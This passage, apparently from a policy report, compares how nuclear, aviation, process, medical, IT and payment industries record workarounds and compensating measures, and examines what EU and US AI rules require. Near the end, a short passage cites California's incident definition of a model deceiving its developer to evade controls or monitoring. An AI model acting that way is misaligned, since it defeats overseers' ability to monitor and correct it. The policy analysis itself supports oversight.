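| Licensee event report | An event or condition crosses a threshold in the federal rule | The NRC reviews the report and closes it |

The same fault can appear in three of a plant's records. Suppose an automatic valve fails and operators open it by hand for four months. The plant adds the manual action to its workaround list, writes a work order for the valve, and reports the fault in its corrective action programme. Unless the failure breaches a licence condition or causes some other reportable event, the NRC receives no event report during those months. If the reactor then trips and an operator forgets the valve, the company has to report the trip, and the investigators should find the workaround in the older records.

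EPRI describes similar links for other power plants. Every workaround needs a work order, and a deficiency that is large enough or recurs too often should also go into the company's corrective action programme, where someone investigates the cause. In the 2002 procedure, the NRC had its inspectors verify that nuclear plants were entering workaround problems in their corrective action programmes. The records are separate but can be traced to one another through the work order numbers.

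Event reports can also cover a lasting state, which the AI incident definitions in the first section barely allow for. One reporting threshold in the rule is a condition that the plant's technical specifications prohibit. These are the part of the licence that sets out which equipment must work and for how long the reactor may run without it. In 2020 the NRC found that the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania had broken the reporting rule over such a condition. The company can report a prohibited condition only if it recognises that the plant is in one, whereas a trip is hard to overlook.

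### Rules for the measure itself

*To Be or Not to Be (Shutdown)* (Lochbaum, 2013) explains that the specifications set out how long a reactor may keep running when a component they cover is clearly broken, and what compensatory measures the company must take. Lochbaum wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Less obvious faults require judgement. In his example, the cooling for a room that houses an emergency diesel generator is impaired. Workers test it in January, when it is 18°F outside and the equipment in the room is off, and the temperature stays just below the limit. The test is weak evidence of how the cooling would perform on a hot day with the generator running, so it probably wouldn't justify keeping the reactor on.

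The NRC's guidance for judgements like this, Inspection Manual Chapter 0326, *Operability Determinations*, describes compensatory measures. If a measure involves a temporary change to the plant or its procedures, the company assesses that change separately under 10 CFR 50.59, the rule on when it can make a change without asking the NRC first. Under the 2026 procedure, NRC inspectors check that the measure is in place, works as intended and doesn't make the system run in a way that conflicts with its safety function. They also check whether the company has considered how other faults in the plant could affect the measure and whether it needs a licence amendment.

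An example from EPRI shows why a measure needs its own review. Suppose a fire-fighting water system keeps going off by mistake, and staff isolate it. This stops the false discharges but leaves the area without the system if a fire starts.

### What inspectors have found

The River Bend plant in Louisiana shut down unexpectedly on 25 December 2014 while running at 85% of capacity. The feedwater system, which supplies cooling water to the reactor, then had problems, and several circuit breakers malfunctioned. The NRC concluded that the plant's training simulator could not reproduce all the problems operators might face in such a shutdown, and that as a result the operators took some actions that unnecessarily complicated the response.

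An activist's blog post, *look what my complaint did discovered* (2015), reproduces what appears to be the company's own analysis. According to this text, staff had not passed on equipment problems for inclusion in the simulator, and nobody had identified the conditions as an operator workaround or burden. The checklist for keeping the simulator up to date also did not include a review of the workaround list. If the text is genuine, even a complete list would not have been enough to keep the simulator up to date, because the people who maintained it had no instruction to read the list.

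In a 2024 report, the NRC found that staff at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania had moved a pump that the plant relied on for use after extensive damage. They had put it in a place that the procedure did not allow, inside the area that the event was assumed to affect. They had not made sure that anyone was tracking its location or arranged for another pump to stand in as a compensatory measure. The NRC rated the finding green, the lowest of its four levels of significance.

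At another plant, the NRC (2000) found several cases in which staff had failed to write a problem report or to assess whether faulty equipment could still do its job, and others in which corrections were late or not fully effective. These violations and the Peach Bottom pump show that staff at plants with elaborate recording systems can leave a fault or a change out of the records, and that it may take an outsider to notice. Neither finding concerns operator workarounds in EPRI's sense, since the pump was a change to the plant and the violations were about faults in general.

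### Building a list from nothing

EPRI advises a plant with no list to start with the simplest log available, even a paper book at the control board or in the shift supervisors' office. Staff then survey the plant, ask operators to describe the workarounds they know of, ideally with photographs, and check the maintenance backlog for faults that operators are working around until they are repaired. Technical staff discuss the risk of each workaround and make sure each has a work order with a suitable priority. Supervisors go over the list with every shift. Temporary alterations such as jumpers and suppressed alarms go in a separate log.

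EPRI expects the list to improve as operators see that entries lead to repairs, which is also what Alter's theory would predict.

Workarounds that have become institutionalised are harder to recognise. EPRI's example is the same bypass valve as in the oil cooler case. At some plants, operators have probably been opening that valve for so long that it seems to be the normal way to run the turbine. Each method of building the list works poorly for such workarounds. An operator who learned the job with the valve open will not mention it when asked about workarounds. The backlog contains no work order if nobody thinks anything needs repair. Someone walking through the plant sees an open valve but cannot tell that it is a workaround without knowing the original design.

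Some institutionalised practices have spread across the industry. EPRI describes how operators used to fit a "cheater" bar to the handwheel of a motor-operated valve to get more leverage when it would not close completely. In one accident, the extra force burst the gearbox and the flying metal killed the operations staff. A survey at that plant might not have identified the bar as a workaround, because staff at other plants used one too.

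### What a procedure can't show about practice

EPRI's guideline prints the 21 questions its investigators used in interviews, including whether plants had a procedure for workarounds, whether they tracked their total burden, and whether they trained new operators on the written procedures or on the workarounds actually in place. It doesn't tally the answers, so it doesn't show how many plants kept a list of workarounds or whether those lists were accurate. It also describes five accidents in which workarounds played a part, including the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the Apollo 13 explosion. These accidents are good evidence that workarounds can be dangerous, but they don't show that plants with a list have fewer accidents.

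NRC findings are closer to practice because inspectors look at real plants, but they check only samples and mostly report problems. A plant without findings may have a good list of workarounds or one that inspectors didn't examine. Because the NRC no longer requires a workaround sample, a fall in findings about workarounds after 2016 could mean better plants or fewer checks.

The length of a list is just as ambiguous. A plant with three open workarounds may repair its equipment quickly, or its operators may have stopped writing entries when managers began to demand justifications after 30 days. To find out, somebody has to compare the list with the plant, and EPRI recommends an occasional walk-through or audit for this.

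## How aviation, process plants, medicine and computer security record compensating measures

Power plant workaround lists mostly cover equipment that plant staff can see and repair. In other industries, the fault often lies in a product that another company designed, so the record has to pass between companies as well as between shifts.

### Aircraft that fly with something broken

An aircraft is airworthy only if it matches its certified design, in which all the equipment works. Read literally, this rule would ground an airliner with a failed landing light even for a daytime flight. Airlines therefore use a minimum equipment list, which names the items that may be out of order during a flight, for how long and on what conditions. Anything that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list has to work.

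The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approves these lists in advance. According to the FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), the manufacturer proposes a master list for the aircraft type, and a board of FAA specialists develops the version that every airline uses as the basis for its own. An airline's list may be stricter than the master list but never looser, and an FAA inspector must approve it. An airline that wants permission to fly with equipment added later out of service must explain how the crew's workload would change, what the aircraft could still do in an emergency and what the next most critical failure would be.

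Suppose a GPS unit fails while the aircraft is at the gate. Someone enters the malfunction in the logbook, and if the unit is on the minimum equipment list, an authorised member of staff can defer the repair. Mechanics first carry out any maintenance procedure the list prescribes, which for some equipment means locking a valve shut, and attach a placard to the dead unit. The crew or the dispatcher follows any operating procedure, such as filing a flight plan that keeps to the fixed airways, and the dispatcher plans the flight around any limits on altitude, weight or weather. These procedures are compensating measures, and each is linked to its underlying condition from the start because staff can't defer the repair without them.

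The deadline depends on the item's category. Airlines have three days to repair a category B item, ten days for C and 120 days for D, not counting the day of discovery. Category A items have individual limits. A category C fault that a pilot reports on 26 January must therefore be repaired by the end of 5 February. An airline can extend a B or C deadline once, by no more than the original interval, and should notify the FAA within 24 hours. Any further extension needs the FAA's approval. An aircraft with an overdue item may not fly, which gives airlines a much stronger incentive to make repairs than the justification that some power plants require after 30 days.

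Strict deadlines also tempt people to close an entry and open a new one for the same fault. The UK Civil Aviation Authority guards against this in *AMC M.A.403(d) Aircraft defects*, under which staff who can't fix a deferred defect at the next maintenance check enter it on a new sheet but keep the original date. A team that rewrote a language model's system prompt for every release could easily hide the age of a patch by dating each line from the latest rewrite, so that a three-year-old patch would look new.

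The FAA expects supervisors to review how many items are deferred on each aircraft, and the reason for any delay, its length and the estimated repair date. It also wants staff to understand that a fault in one system can affect another, and to consider what else might fail en route. The CAA's *AMC M.A.301(b) Continuing airworthiness tasks* asks airlines to consider the cumulative effect of all the deferred defects on an aircraft before they defer another. Neither regulator gives a method for adding them up.

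A list that experts wrote in advance also can't take account of one aircraft's history. Sassofia (2021), a training company, summarises the investigation of a serious incident to an Airbus A319 on 15 September 2006. The master list had allowed the aircraft to leave with a main generator out of order, regardless of any earlier electrical faults, so an airline could have followed it exactly and still sent out an aircraft whose records gave reason for doubt.

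Airlines can defer repair of a broken item even if it caused no incident. The FAA's *Service Difficulty Reporting System* (2023) describes a separate channel for reporting failures, malfunctions and defects to the agency. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) likewise requires companies that hold aircraft designs to collect and analyse reports of defects and other occurrences. Defect reporting affects deferral when a regulator concludes that a fault is unsafe and issues an airworthiness directive, an order to deal with it. According to EASA's *FAQ n.142610*, airlines can't use the equipment list to postpone that work unless the directive allows it.

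### Temporary procedures for a fault in the design

A design fault affects every aircraft built the same way, unlike a deferred defect, which affects only one, and the airline can't repair it until the manufacturer has a solution. In the meantime, Airbus issues Operations Engineering Bulletins (OEBs), temporary procedures that crews apply only in defined conditions. *Mind the OEBs* (2020), an article in Airbus' safety magazine, explains how they work.

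Airbus may issue a bulletin when it identifies a possible risk that no existing procedure or technical solution covers, even if no one has been hurt. Red bulletins concern safety, and white ones concern efficiency, such as avoiding delays or diversions. Airbus consults the aviation authorities on each decision. For a red bulletin, the authorities also issue an airworthiness directive and Airbus amends the flight manual, so crews have to comply.

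On most Airbus types, the crew has a list of the bulletins in force for their aircraft, with the red ones at the top. Crews review the applicable bulletins before every flight, even during a short stop between flights. On some types, airlines can also suppress the normal on-screen procedure for an alert and show a message that sends the crew to the bulletin. This on-screen change supports the bulletin, and maintenance staff have to remove both together.

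A bulletin has no expiry date and applies to each aircraft until mechanics install the permanent modification on it. Airbus therefore asks airlines to report each installation without waiting for the rest of the fleet, so that the documents on board match the equipment. It warns that a crew could endanger a flight by applying a procedure that their aircraft no longer needs. Reporting this way is also a practical answer to the correction cascades that software teams face.

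Airbus reports several events in which crews applied a bulletin that wasn't valid for the aircraft they were flying, a risk that is higher in airlines with mixed fleets. In another event, the crew applied a valid bulletin when its conditions weren't met. Airbus doesn't give a total or compare these events with the ones that bulletins prevented, so the events show only that a compensating measure can do harm. Airbus advises airlines to keep the number of bulletins on each aircraft as low as possible.

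AI suppliers have a similar problem when customers run different versions of a model. A prompt patch that version 3 needs may be useless or harmful on version 4. A hospital could not tell from a single entry reading "fixed in version 4" whether its chatbot still needs the patch.

### Known faults in certified software

Aircraft software can also enter service with faults its developers know about. A problem report records odd behaviour, a departure from the planned development process or an error in the documents. If the report isn't closed when the authority approves the product, it becomes an open problem report. EASA's *The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020) and the FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022) give nearly identical guidance on handling these reports. The guidance applies to electronic systems that could contribute to a "Catastrophic", "Hazardous"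 or "Major" failure, the three most severe grades. Companies may use another method if the authority accepts it.

The developer places each open report in one of four classes:

- **Significant:** the problem could lead to a Major failure or worse, or affect compliance with operating rules.
- **Functional:** it could affect some function, but less severely.
- **Process:** somebody departed from the development process, and this can't affect safety or function.
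- **Life-cycle data:** the problem lies only in the documents or other development records.

If a report fits several classes, the most serious applies. Uncertainty also moves a report into a more serious class. When a company hasn't fully tested a requirement because its process failed, it can't file the problem under "Process", since nobody knows what the missing test would have found.

A Significant problem may stay open at approval only if enough mitigation or justification makes its effect on safety acceptable. A review board typically assesses this. The developer has to document the mitigations, any limits on use, the conditions in which the problem occurs and, for the two upper classes, its technical cause. The resulting summary goes to the other companies affected, and to the authority if it asks.

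One rule in the guidance covers measures that others must carry out. Suppose a cockpit display goes blank for a second when the pilot switches between two modes, and the software company assumes that pilots won't do this near the ground. The company can count that assumption as a mitigation only after confirming it with whoever controls the pilots' procedures. Otherwise it must classify the problem as if the mitigation didn't exist. Similarly, the chatbot's supplier in the invented hospital couldn't call the misfiled chest-pain messages a minor problem on the grounds that nurses read them anyway, unless the hospital had agreed to keep the nurses reading them.

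Neither agency sets a deadline for closing an open report, though closure requires a formal review and a sign-off. FAA guidance counts a problem as resolved, and so eligible for closure, once the company has "corrected or fully mitigated" it. A fault can therefore leave the list while it remains in the software, if another measure fully compensates for it. This resembles the NRC's old worry about nuclear plants that formalise a workaround and stop tracking it. Closing the report may do little harm when the mitigation is a permanent change to the code. If the mitigation is an instruction to pilots, the software company would still need to know that the instruction must stay in force.

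### Process plants and bypassed safety functions

Chemical plants and refineries have automatic systems that shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. For example, when a sensor detects that a tank is nearly full, the system closes the inlet valve. To test or repair the sensor while the plant is running, technicians have to bypass it. During the bypass, nothing automatic will stop an overflow, so the site needs another measure, perhaps an operator who watches a second gauge and can close the valve by hand.

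IEC 61511 (2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety systems in process plants, defines compensating measures as planned and documented methods of managing risk while the site knows that a safety system is degraded. A plant may keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that the compensating measures reduce the risk enough. The plant must set a maximum time for the bypass, make sure that operators know about it, and record its status in a bypass log. Someone with authority must approve the bypass, but the company decides who that is. Because the plant has to make the log entry when it disables protection, the entry should exist before there is any incident to report.

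Norway's regulations for offshore oil and gas go further on planning. Companies must decide in advance which measures they will take if somebody overrides or disconnects a safety system, so an operator who bypasses a gas detector doesn't have to invent a measure on the spot. Companies must also put the measures in place as quickly as possible and know the status of all such impairments at all times.

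In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers bypasses in its rule on managing change at plants with highly hazardous chemicals, 29 CFR 1910.119. Before a plant changes its technology, equipment or procedures, it must address the technical basis, the effect on safety, how long the change is needed and who has to authorise it. OSHA warns in its guidance that temporary changes have caused catastrophes and tend to become permanent if nobody controls them. It advises employers to set a time limit, monitor it, and check at the end that the equipment and procedures are back to their original state.

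Incident investigation is a separate duty under the same OSHA rule. A plant must start investigating within 48 hours of an event that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release of chemicals. The report must list the contributing factors, so it should include a forgotten bypass that contributed, but by then the log can no longer help prevent the event.

A compensating measure that works can also distort the plant's data. IEC 61511 requires plants to compare how often their safety functions have to act with the rate the designers assumed. If the tank fills too far during a bypass and the operator closes the valve by hand, the automatic system may record no trip. Unless the operator logs the intervention, the plant will underestimate how often it needs the protection. The triage nurse's unlogged catches have the same effect.

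### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separates events from measures more explicitly than any of the regulators above. Part 803 of its device regulations covers adverse events, and part 806 covers corrections and removals. A correction is a repair, adjustment, relabelling, inspection or similar action that leaves the device where people use it, and can include monitoring patients. A removal takes the device elsewhere for such work.

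Under part 803, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Part 806 requires a manufacturer to report its own action when it starts a correction or removal to reduce a risk to health. It has ten working days to report this to the FDA, whether or not the fault has injured anyone.

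Suppose a company sells AI software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, and its engineers find that the software misses some strokes when a scanner uses a particular setting. The company sends every hospital new instructions not to rely on the software at that setting. This would very probably count as a correction. The company's report on it would describe the fault and the actions taken and planned, give the number of devices, and list any injuries with the numbers of the matching adverse event reports. The adverse event form has fields for the type of remedial action and the number of the correction report, so a reader can get from either report to the other.

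When a correction doesn't meet the reporting threshold, the company must still record a description of it and the reasons for not reporting it, and a designated person must review both. The company must keep this record for two years beyond the expected life of the device. Few of the other systems require anyone to justify leaving a measure out.

The separation isn't complete, because a company doesn't have to file a correction report if it has already given the FDA the same information in an adverse event report. The correction may then be recorded only as part of an event. Part 806 also sets no deadline for replacing a correction with a permanent repair. It applies only to manufacturers and importers, so if hospital staff notice the missed strokes themselves and start checking every such scan twice, it doesn't require them to report the extra checks, however long they continue.

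### Health software in England

England's NHS has two safety standards for health IT systems. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the system. Both require a hazard log, which lists the ways the system could harm patients, and a safety incident management log, which tracks events that have occurred. The manufacturer and the user organisation each have a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, who oversees the work and approves the safety documents.

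A hazard can be entered in the hazard log as soon as somebody foresees it, even before the first patient uses the system. In the invented hospital, the supplier's log might list "urgent message filed as routine", with possible causes, a risk rating and the controls that reduce the risk. The supplier could pass the remaining risk on to the hospital, which would then record the triage nurse's reading of the messages as a control in its own hazard log. If a nurse missed a message and a patient came to harm, staff would enter the event in the incident log and reconsider whether the hazard log still justified using the system.

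These standards define health IT broadly enough to include software that uses AI. NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribing tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, requires compliance with both standards. A clinician's duty to check the draft is therefore the kind of control that belongs in the log.

A hazard log is not quite a register of compensating measures, because it puts permanent design features, staff training and stopgaps in the same column, and neither standard requires a closing condition for the stopgaps. The log has to change when the system changes or new evidence appears, but a stopgap can stay in it indefinitely. The hospital could solve this by adding a column for closing conditions.

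### Known errors and payment cards

IT departments distinguish an incident, which is an interruption or loss of quality in a service, from a problem, which is the cause of one or more incidents. In ITIL, widely used guidance on running IT services, a known error is a problem that staff have analysed but not resolved. ISO/IEC 20000-1 (2018), the international standard on the subject, requires organisations to record known errors and make the information available to the people who need it. Fujitsu kept a known error log for Horizon, the accounting system in Britain's post offices.

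The record describes the fault and usually a workaround, such as "clear the queue and print again". When the next user calls, the helpdesk finds the entry, applies the workaround and closes the incident. If the helpdesk links each call to the entry, the organisation can count how often people need the workaround. The EPRI forms have no field for this count. It leaves out users who have learned to clear the queue themselves. Neither ITIL nor the ISO standard sets a general deadline, so a known error can stay open until someone funds a fix or retires the system.

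Shops and other companies that handle payment card data have to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). A company that can't meet a requirement because of a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint can use a compensating control instead and record it on a worksheet. The worksheet has fields for the constraint, the control, the objective of the original requirement, the added risk, how the control was tested, and how the company will maintain it.

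A shop with an old till that can't run current security software might put the till on its own network and monitor all the traffic. This control has to protect the till about as well as the missing software would. It also has to go beyond what the standard already demands, so the shop can't count monitoring that it would have to do anyway. An assessor has to re-evaluate the control at each annual assessment, much as the hospital reviews its dose filter every six months. But the shop can renew the same worksheet every year, and it would handle an attack on the till under a separate incident response plan, with no requirement to link the attack to the worksheet.

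### Workarounds in vulnerability records

Public records of security vulnerabilities have fields for workarounds too. A CVE record gives a vulnerability a shared ID number, and its current format has an optional field for workarounds, separate from the fields for solutions and known exploits. CSAF, a machine-readable format for security advisories, has a list of remediations, each with a category. The categories in version 2.0 are workaround, mitigation, vendor fix, no fix available, and no fix planned.

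CSAF's distinction between workarounds and mitigations is useful outside security. A workaround avoids exposure, for example by switching off the vulnerable feature, while a mitigation only reduces the risk. In the hospital, booking eye appointments by telephone is a workaround because patients no longer encounter the fault. The triage nurse's reading of messages is a mitigation because she will miss some.

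The supplier or another authorised body publishes these records when it discloses a vulnerability, even if no attack has occurred. Suppliers can change a CSAF entry when a fix appears, but the workaround has no expiry date. More importantly, the records describe what customers could do, but not which customers have done it, who is responsible, or whether anyone switched a disabled feature back on after installing the fix. A customer still needs its own register, with the CVE number in the column for the underlying condition.

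### Reviewing measures together or one at a time

Of these fields, aviation comes closest to an aggregate review. Supervisors count the deferred defects on each aircraft, and airlines have to consider their combined effect. Companies that leave software problems open must look for relationships between them, which would catch two faults that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Airbus crews read all the bulletins for their aircraft, and Airbus tries to keep the number low, but nobody has to rate the bulletins' combined effect.

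Norwegian offshore companies must know about all their impaired safety systems at once, and a bypass log gives any plant the list it needs to review its bypasses together. The hazard analysis under IEC 61511 still covers each bypass separately. The English standards require the organisation to judge whether the system as a whole is safe enough. This means going through every hazard, but not adding up the work that the controls create. US device corrections, payment card worksheets and vulnerability records go through their procedures one at a time. IT departments decide whether to review known errors together.

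Even the aviation rules fall short of EPRI's guideline, which has shift supervisors judge the total burden on operators. The FAA considers crew workload when it evaluates some new items, but it does so before anything has broken and looks at each item separately. If a crew has three deferred defects whose procedures all fall in the same busy ten minutes before landing, the crew has to rely on somebody noticing the overlap that day.

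| Record | What leads to an entry | Who approves it | When it ends | Link to incident reports | Joint review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred aircraft defect | A listed item breaks | FAA approves the list; airline staff approve the deferral | Repair in 3, 10 or 120 days, or by the item's own limit | Separate channel for failures and defects | Yes, for each aircraft |
| Airbus bulletin | Airbus finds a risk that no procedure or fix covers | Airbus, in consultation with authorities | Mechanics install the fix on that aircraft | An event may prompt one, but none is necessary | Crews read all of them; no joint rating |
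| Open problem report | A known problem remains at approval | Usually a review board | Formal review; no deadline | No event necessary | Partly, through links between reports |
| Bypass log | Staff disable a safety function | A person the company authorises | Maximum time that the company sets | Separate investigation | List available; analysis for each bypass |
| US device correction | Manufacturer acts to reduce a health risk | Manufacturer decides and reports to the FDA | No date in part 806 | Each report can cite the other's number | No |
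| English hazard log | Staff foresee a way to harm patients | Clinical safety officer | No date; staff update it | Incidents prompt a new look at the hazard | Yes for overall safety, no for workload |
| Known error record | Staff analyse a problem but can't yet resolve it | IT department | Permanent fix or retirement | Helpdesk can link each incident | Up to the department |
| Payment card worksheet | Company can't meet a requirement | Company, subject to its assessor | New evaluation every year | None required | No |
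| CVE or CSAF workaround | Supplier discloses a vulnerability | Publisher of the record | No expiry | No attack necessary | No |

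## What AI laws, standards and developers' own records cover

None of the AI laws and standards discussed here requires an organisation to keep a list of the compensating measures in force around a system. Several require information that would go into one, such as logs, descriptions of safety measures or the reasons for a change. When the public record doesn't mention a measure, there may be no rule requiring a record, the organisation may keep one without publishing it, or nobody may have written anything down. Anyone can check the rules and a company's published documents, but these can't settle whether a private record exists.

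### When the EU's rules apply

The European Union's AI Act places most of its record-keeping duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit among its examples of high-risk systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. In the invented hospital, the chatbot's supplier is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

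Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The delay covers logging, quality management, corrective action and deployers' duties. In practice, it will probably delay monitoring and incident reporting too, because the articles on them, though in another chapter, depend on the postponed rules on which systems count as high-risk.

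The Omnibus also gives providers a reason to prefer a workaround to a repair. Under a recital published on EUR-Lex, a type of system already on the market before these dates can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Suppose a company has sold CV-sorting software since 2026 and finds that it undervalues foreign degrees. If the company redesigns the ranking model in 2028, it may have to bring the whole system into line with the Act and put it through a formal conformity assessment. If it instead tells customers to have a recruiter read every CV with a foreign degree, the design stays the same and the company avoids both. The recital gives no examples of a significant change, so it is unclear how regulators would treat a new output filter or a rewritten system prompt.

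### Serious incidents and the faults that staff catch

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten days if someone has died. The limit is two days for widespread infringements and for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (European Commission, *Article 73*, text as amended in 2026). The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on this by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

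The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't require incidents to be reported unless they are serious. The guidance lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions. Providers have to report these only if they lead to serious harm to people, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

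The hospital chatbot misfiled twice as many messages in February as in January, which would be a significant drop in accuracy, but the nurses missed 50 misfiled messages in each month. Even if the chatbot counts as high-risk, as software that sorts emergency patients likely does, the authority would have received about the same number of reports in both months, and only about patients who came to serious harm.

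The draft is less clear about the 50 messages that the nurses missed. One of its examples of indirect harm is a faulty image analysis that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis, which suggests that the duty to report still applies when a person's decision comes between the system's error and the harm. But the draft excludes incidents that are due to "unexpected errors by the system-users", and a supplier could argue that a nurse who overlooks a misfiled message has made such an error. If authorities accepted that argument, adding a human check would reduce the number of reportable incidents even when the check failed.

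Article 73 does bring some patches into the record, because a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The draft's list of relevant alterations includes software updates, configuration changes and changes to log files. A new line in the system prompt would probably count as a configuration change, so the authority might hear about it within days. But the change would be recorded in that incident's file, and neither the article nor the draft requires the provider to report later whether the line is still there.

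### Where a measure could appear in the files

The EU AI Act comes closest to the idea of a compensating measure in Article 9, on risk management. Providers must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and add mitigation and control measures for risks they can't eliminate. Their technical documentation must describe the risk management system, the arrangements for human oversight and relevant changes during the system's life, so it should include a supplier's output filter. But the Act, like England's hazard logs, doesn't require the supplier to give the filter an owner or a closing condition, or to mark it as a stopgap.

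Several other articles would produce useful pieces of a record:

- **Logging (Article 12):** High-risk systems must record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. If the triage nurse moved a misfiled message to the urgent pile inside the chatbot's software, the log might show it, and someone could count her catches. If she telephoned the patient instead, the log would show nothing.
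- **Quality management (Article 17):** The European Commission's *Article 17* requires written procedures for managing modifications, reporting serious incidents and keeping records. They are separate items, and nothing in the article links a modification to the fault that made it necessary.
- **Corrective action (Article 20):** A provider that believes its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell deployers. A filter that brings the system back within the rules could count as the correction, even though the fault is still in the model.
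- **Monitoring after sale (Article 72):** Providers must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime.

The European Commission's *Recital 155* says this monitoring should let providers learn from experience and take corrective action in time, but its *Article 72* refers to data that deployers "may" provide. If the hospital doesn't pass on the errors its nurses catch, the supplier may think the chatbot works well. The Commission has to publish guidance by 2 September 2027 with a voluntary template for monitoring plans. Adding a question to the template about how customers' staff make up for the system's errors would take little effort.

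A technical standard may also have a place for records of workarounds. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes prEN 18286, an October 2025 draft that turns Article 17 into controls that companies can put in place and audit.

Deployers have fewer duties. Under Article 26 they must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform the provider and authorities about serious incidents and certain risks. They don't have to list the measures they have added around the system. This matters for the hospital because its own staff run all four measures in its register.

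| Measure | If the supplier introduces it | If the hospital introduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Line in the system prompt about fasting times | Documentation, if it is a relevant change | No specific record |
| Filter that blocks replies containing a dose | Risk management file and documentation | No specific record |
| Telephone booking for the eye clinics | Possibly the instructions for use | No specific record |
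| Nurse who reads messages about chest pain | Instructions for use, as human oversight | The hospital must assign the overseer, but need not count catches |

The hospital could legally become the provider, and take on the provider's duties, if it changed the system so much that it served a different purpose or no longer met the Act's requirements. A line about fasting times is very unlikely to change the system that much.

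Data protection law already applies, and to many more systems. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training text on that law, explains that organisations can deal with a risk by technical measures, which change the system, or organisational measures, which change how people use it. Its example is a university whose software forecasts results badly for students from non-traditional backgrounds. The university might make those forecasts by hand, especially if there are few such students. The text accepts this workaround but warns that missing or inadequate organisational measures may themselves break the law. The university therefore has a legal reason to remember why it makes the forecasts by hand. If it had to carry out a data protection impact assessment, the assessment would have to describe the measures against the risk but wouldn't need a closing condition.

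### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks. Their providers have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents "and possible corrective measures to address them". This duty covers only measures that address a serious incident, so it doesn't cover a filter that a company adds before anything has gone wrong.

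The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, describing the safety mitigations in place, which can include input and output filters, and their limitations. They must update the report when the original reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. This is the nearest thing in the EU's rules to a register of workarounds, and it is required even if no incident has occurred. But it covers only systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so it would leave out OpenAI's instruction about goblins and a patch for wrong medical advice to individual patients.

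According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code also requires companies to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and giving assurance that it works. The owners are responsible for risks rather than for individual measures, as they would be in a register. If one manager owns the risk of biological weapons and the company has six filters against it, that manager is in some sense accountable for all six, but somebody still has to know which of them make up for a fault that the next model might not have.

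The AI Office can ask companies about records they don't publish. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, and that some covered safety, security and the monitoring of models after release. A company that replies with incorrect or misleading information risks a fine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission has not named the recipients of the August requests, so outsiders may never learn which companies could produce a list of their measures.

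### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the largest AI models since January 2026. It defines a critical safety incident as one of four events:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
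- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A compensating measure can therefore appear in a report when it fails, for example when a model evades its monitor. If the monitor catches every attempt to evade it, there is no critical safety incident, however many attempts the model makes.

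SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model. These documents can mention filters and monitoring, but the law doesn't require developers to list those in use. Unlike the code, it also doesn't require them to describe each mitigation's limitations.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined incidents to include critical failures of technical or administrative controls that showed a higher risk of critical harm. Developers would therefore have had to report such a failure of a compensating measure before anyone was hurt. The final law follows California's approach more closely. Under either definition, the state would learn about a control because it failed, and would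 not receive a list of working controls.

### NIST's two databases

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. *Manage*, part of the framework's companion playbook, suggests two separate databases. One holds reported errors, near misses, incidents and negative impacts, with their dates, severity and the responses to them. The other holds changes to the system, with the reason for each change and how staff made, tested and deployed it.

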